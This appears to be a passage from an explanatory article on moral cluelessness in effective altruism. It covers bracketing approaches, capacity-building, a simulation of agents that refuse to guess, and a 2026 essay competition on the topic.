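| Option | Event happens? | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A | No | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B | Yes | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B | No | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Bottom-up bracketing ignores persons 2 and 3, since either option could be better for each of them, and chooses A because it is better for person 1. But B produces more total welfare whatever happens. Top-down bracketing chooses B because we can compare the totals for all three people together, and Kollin and colleagues prefer it for that reason.

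*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), another of the prize-winning essays, defends choosing A. It argues that individual people matter morally, rather than an abstract total, and that person 1 is the only one with a clear complaint about either option. DiGiovanni found this approach more plausible after reading the essay. The approach still seems to have a serious drawback, since everyone knows in advance that A will do less good overall.

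The same table shows why it matters how we divide up the consequences. If we treat persons 2 and 3 as a single unit, that unit gets 10 from A and 20 from B in either case. Under bottom-up bracketing, we then keep that unit and choose B, even though only the grouping has changed.

The natural units are people, but actions affect who will exist, as in the example of the old lady crossing the road. Suppose Alice will be born only if a donor buys bed nets. If never existing counts as zero for her and her life would be happy, buying the nets is clearly better for her. Enormous numbers of future people would be in a similar position, some better off if the donor buys the nets and others if the donor doesn't, so they would come back into the calculation and make it indeterminate again. Regions of space and time avoid this problem more easily, but as Clifton admits, a region of space doesn't seem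 to be the kind of thing that matters morally.

Top-down bracketing can also give no answer when the best option differs between the largest groups. In Clifton's example, a campaign to reduce meat-eating would spare farmed animals but might increase the number of wild animals living bad lives. The campaign could therefore be good for a group that includes the farmed animals but bad for one that includes the wild animals.

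Both versions can also go round in circles. In this table, a question mark stands for a value that could be very good or very bad, independently of the others:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | ? | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | ? |
| C | ? | 0 | 1 |

We can compare A with B only for person 1, for whom A is better, so A ranks above B. Likewise, B ranks above C because of person 2, and C ranks above A because of person 3. Someone who followed these rankings one swap at a time could pay for each swap and end up where they started. Kollin and colleagues show that a version of top-down bracketing designed for sequences of choices avoids such losses. This version doesn't yet determine how much to spend on information that would change which effects can be compared.

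In practice, bracketing favours helping people now over trying to influence the far future. It can still allow work to reduce existential risk, since a catastrophe would also kill people alive today. A donor who was confident that a project lowered that danger could count the present lives it protected, but would have to compare it with bed nets on that basis alone. If nobody could tell whether the project made people alive today safer, the donor would lose even this reason to fund it.

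A commenter on Clifton's forum post *Bracketing cluelessness* (2025) feared that people who bracket would lose influence to those willing to make provisional guesses and learn from mistakes. This worry is reasonable, but someone who brackets might be clueless about whether that loss of influence would be bad.

### Building knowledge and resources first

Vinding thinks the best-supported strategies are researching which projects do good and building up money and skilled people. Future altruists could use these resources for whatever turns out to be worthwhile. New considerations have often reversed the case for a specific project, but less often the case for learning more. Vinding also cites evidence that people's basic values are fairly stable through adulthood, so those who save resources for good causes will probably still care about those causes later.

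DiGiovanni replies that capacity-building has side effects too. Saving money and recruiting people could influence who controls AI or which values become permanent, and nobody knows whether that influence would be good. For example, some of the early interest in AI safety may have helped create AI companies. Vinding accepts that the side effects could be large but doesn't think they rule out a weaker preference for building capacity.

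Research may not be clearly worth doing even if it leads to a better-justified project. Suppose that without the research, a donor would later fund a project worth +20 under one probability distribution and −10 under another. If she does the research, she would instead find a project worth +3 under both. The second project is positive under both distributions, but it is better than the first under only one of them. Maximality therefore gives her no reason to do the research.

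This is better evidence of how little maximality allows than of research being useless. Someone who accepts degrees of preference could reasonably favour research, particularly if it costs little and doesn't attract people to a dangerous technology. The strength of the case depends on whether research can narrow the ranges that matter. It can probably do so for questions such as whether safety work speeds up AI companies, but not for how good the world will be in a million years.

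### A simulation of clueless agents

*The Learning Trap* (2026) uses a computer simulation to test what happens to agents that refuse to guess. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 designed the simulation and wrote the essay, and the software engineer who submitted it reproduced the results.

In the first model, agents choose 500 times between ten interventions and a safe option worth nothing. About half the interventions are harmful, and an agent that tries one gets a noisy signal of how good it is. The simulation ran 300 times with each kind of agent:

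| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Uses a single set of probabilities | About 661 |
| Free picker | Picks at random from options that no other clearly beats | About 670 |
| Defaulter | Acts only if an intervention looks good under every distribution | 0 |
| Random | Picks any intervention | About 0 |

The defaulter began with ranges so wide that no option looked clearly good, and because it never acted, its ranges never narrowed. The free picker started with the same beliefs but tried options anyway. It cut the number of options it couldn't rule out from eleven to fewer than two within 100 steps, and did as well as the precise agent.

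The second model has one choice and no feedback. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. *The Learning Trap* concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases. But the guess was random and unrelated to the truth, so this result follows almost directly from the design and doesn't test whether real guesses contain some knowledge.

The third model compares staying in a familiar area, worth 1 unit per step, with exploring an unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar area is good, it yields 2 units per step. If it is bad, the explorer pays 50 units once and goes home. With T steps available, exploring is better if the chance that the area is good is above 51 / (T + 51):

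| Steps available | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 250 | 17% |
| 500 | 9% |

If there are 500 steps, someone whose estimates of the chance range from 15% to 90% should therefore explore. Exploring is better under every distribution in that range, so even maximality favours it.

DiGiovanni gives three replies. First, the unawareness argument doesn't imply that anyone should do nothing, so it isn't a reason to be the defaulter. Second, discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could change an action's sign. Third, nobody knows how many steps humanity has left, so we can't say whether the benefits of exploring will arrive in time.

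The simulation is good evidence against treating inaction as the safe choice when mistakes are small and results are visible. Existential risk often lacks both features. If a bad discovery ended humanity and left nothing for the remaining steps, exploring would be worth 2T on success and zero on failure, while staying home would be worth T. Exploring would need a 50% chance of success to match staying home, however many steps there were, so the range from 15% to 90% would not settle which is better.

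### The 2026 competition

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held an essay competition called *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) from 17 to 23 August. The mixed-action, graded-preference and bottom-up essays were the winners. West's essay on unawareness as unfinished thinking and Buhler's train story were also entries. According to Will Aldred, one of the organisers, there were 76 entries. First prize was $2,500, and Vinding's essay was among those that shared second place, which each received $1,500.

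The judges did not award a further prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry. They saw some promise in the winning essays, but none had significantly changed their minds.

The three judges were DiGiovanni, Clifton and Mogensen. DiGiovanni credits Clifton with key points in the case for suspending judgement, and they wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness* with Kollin and Macé. Mogensen was more independent, having also argued that we should reject any philosophical argument that implies no action is better than another. The result is some evidence that no entry contained an easy refutation, but weak evidence that the three premises are true. A panel with no stake in the argument would be a better test. Aldred says that the large prize remains open and that the judges may change.
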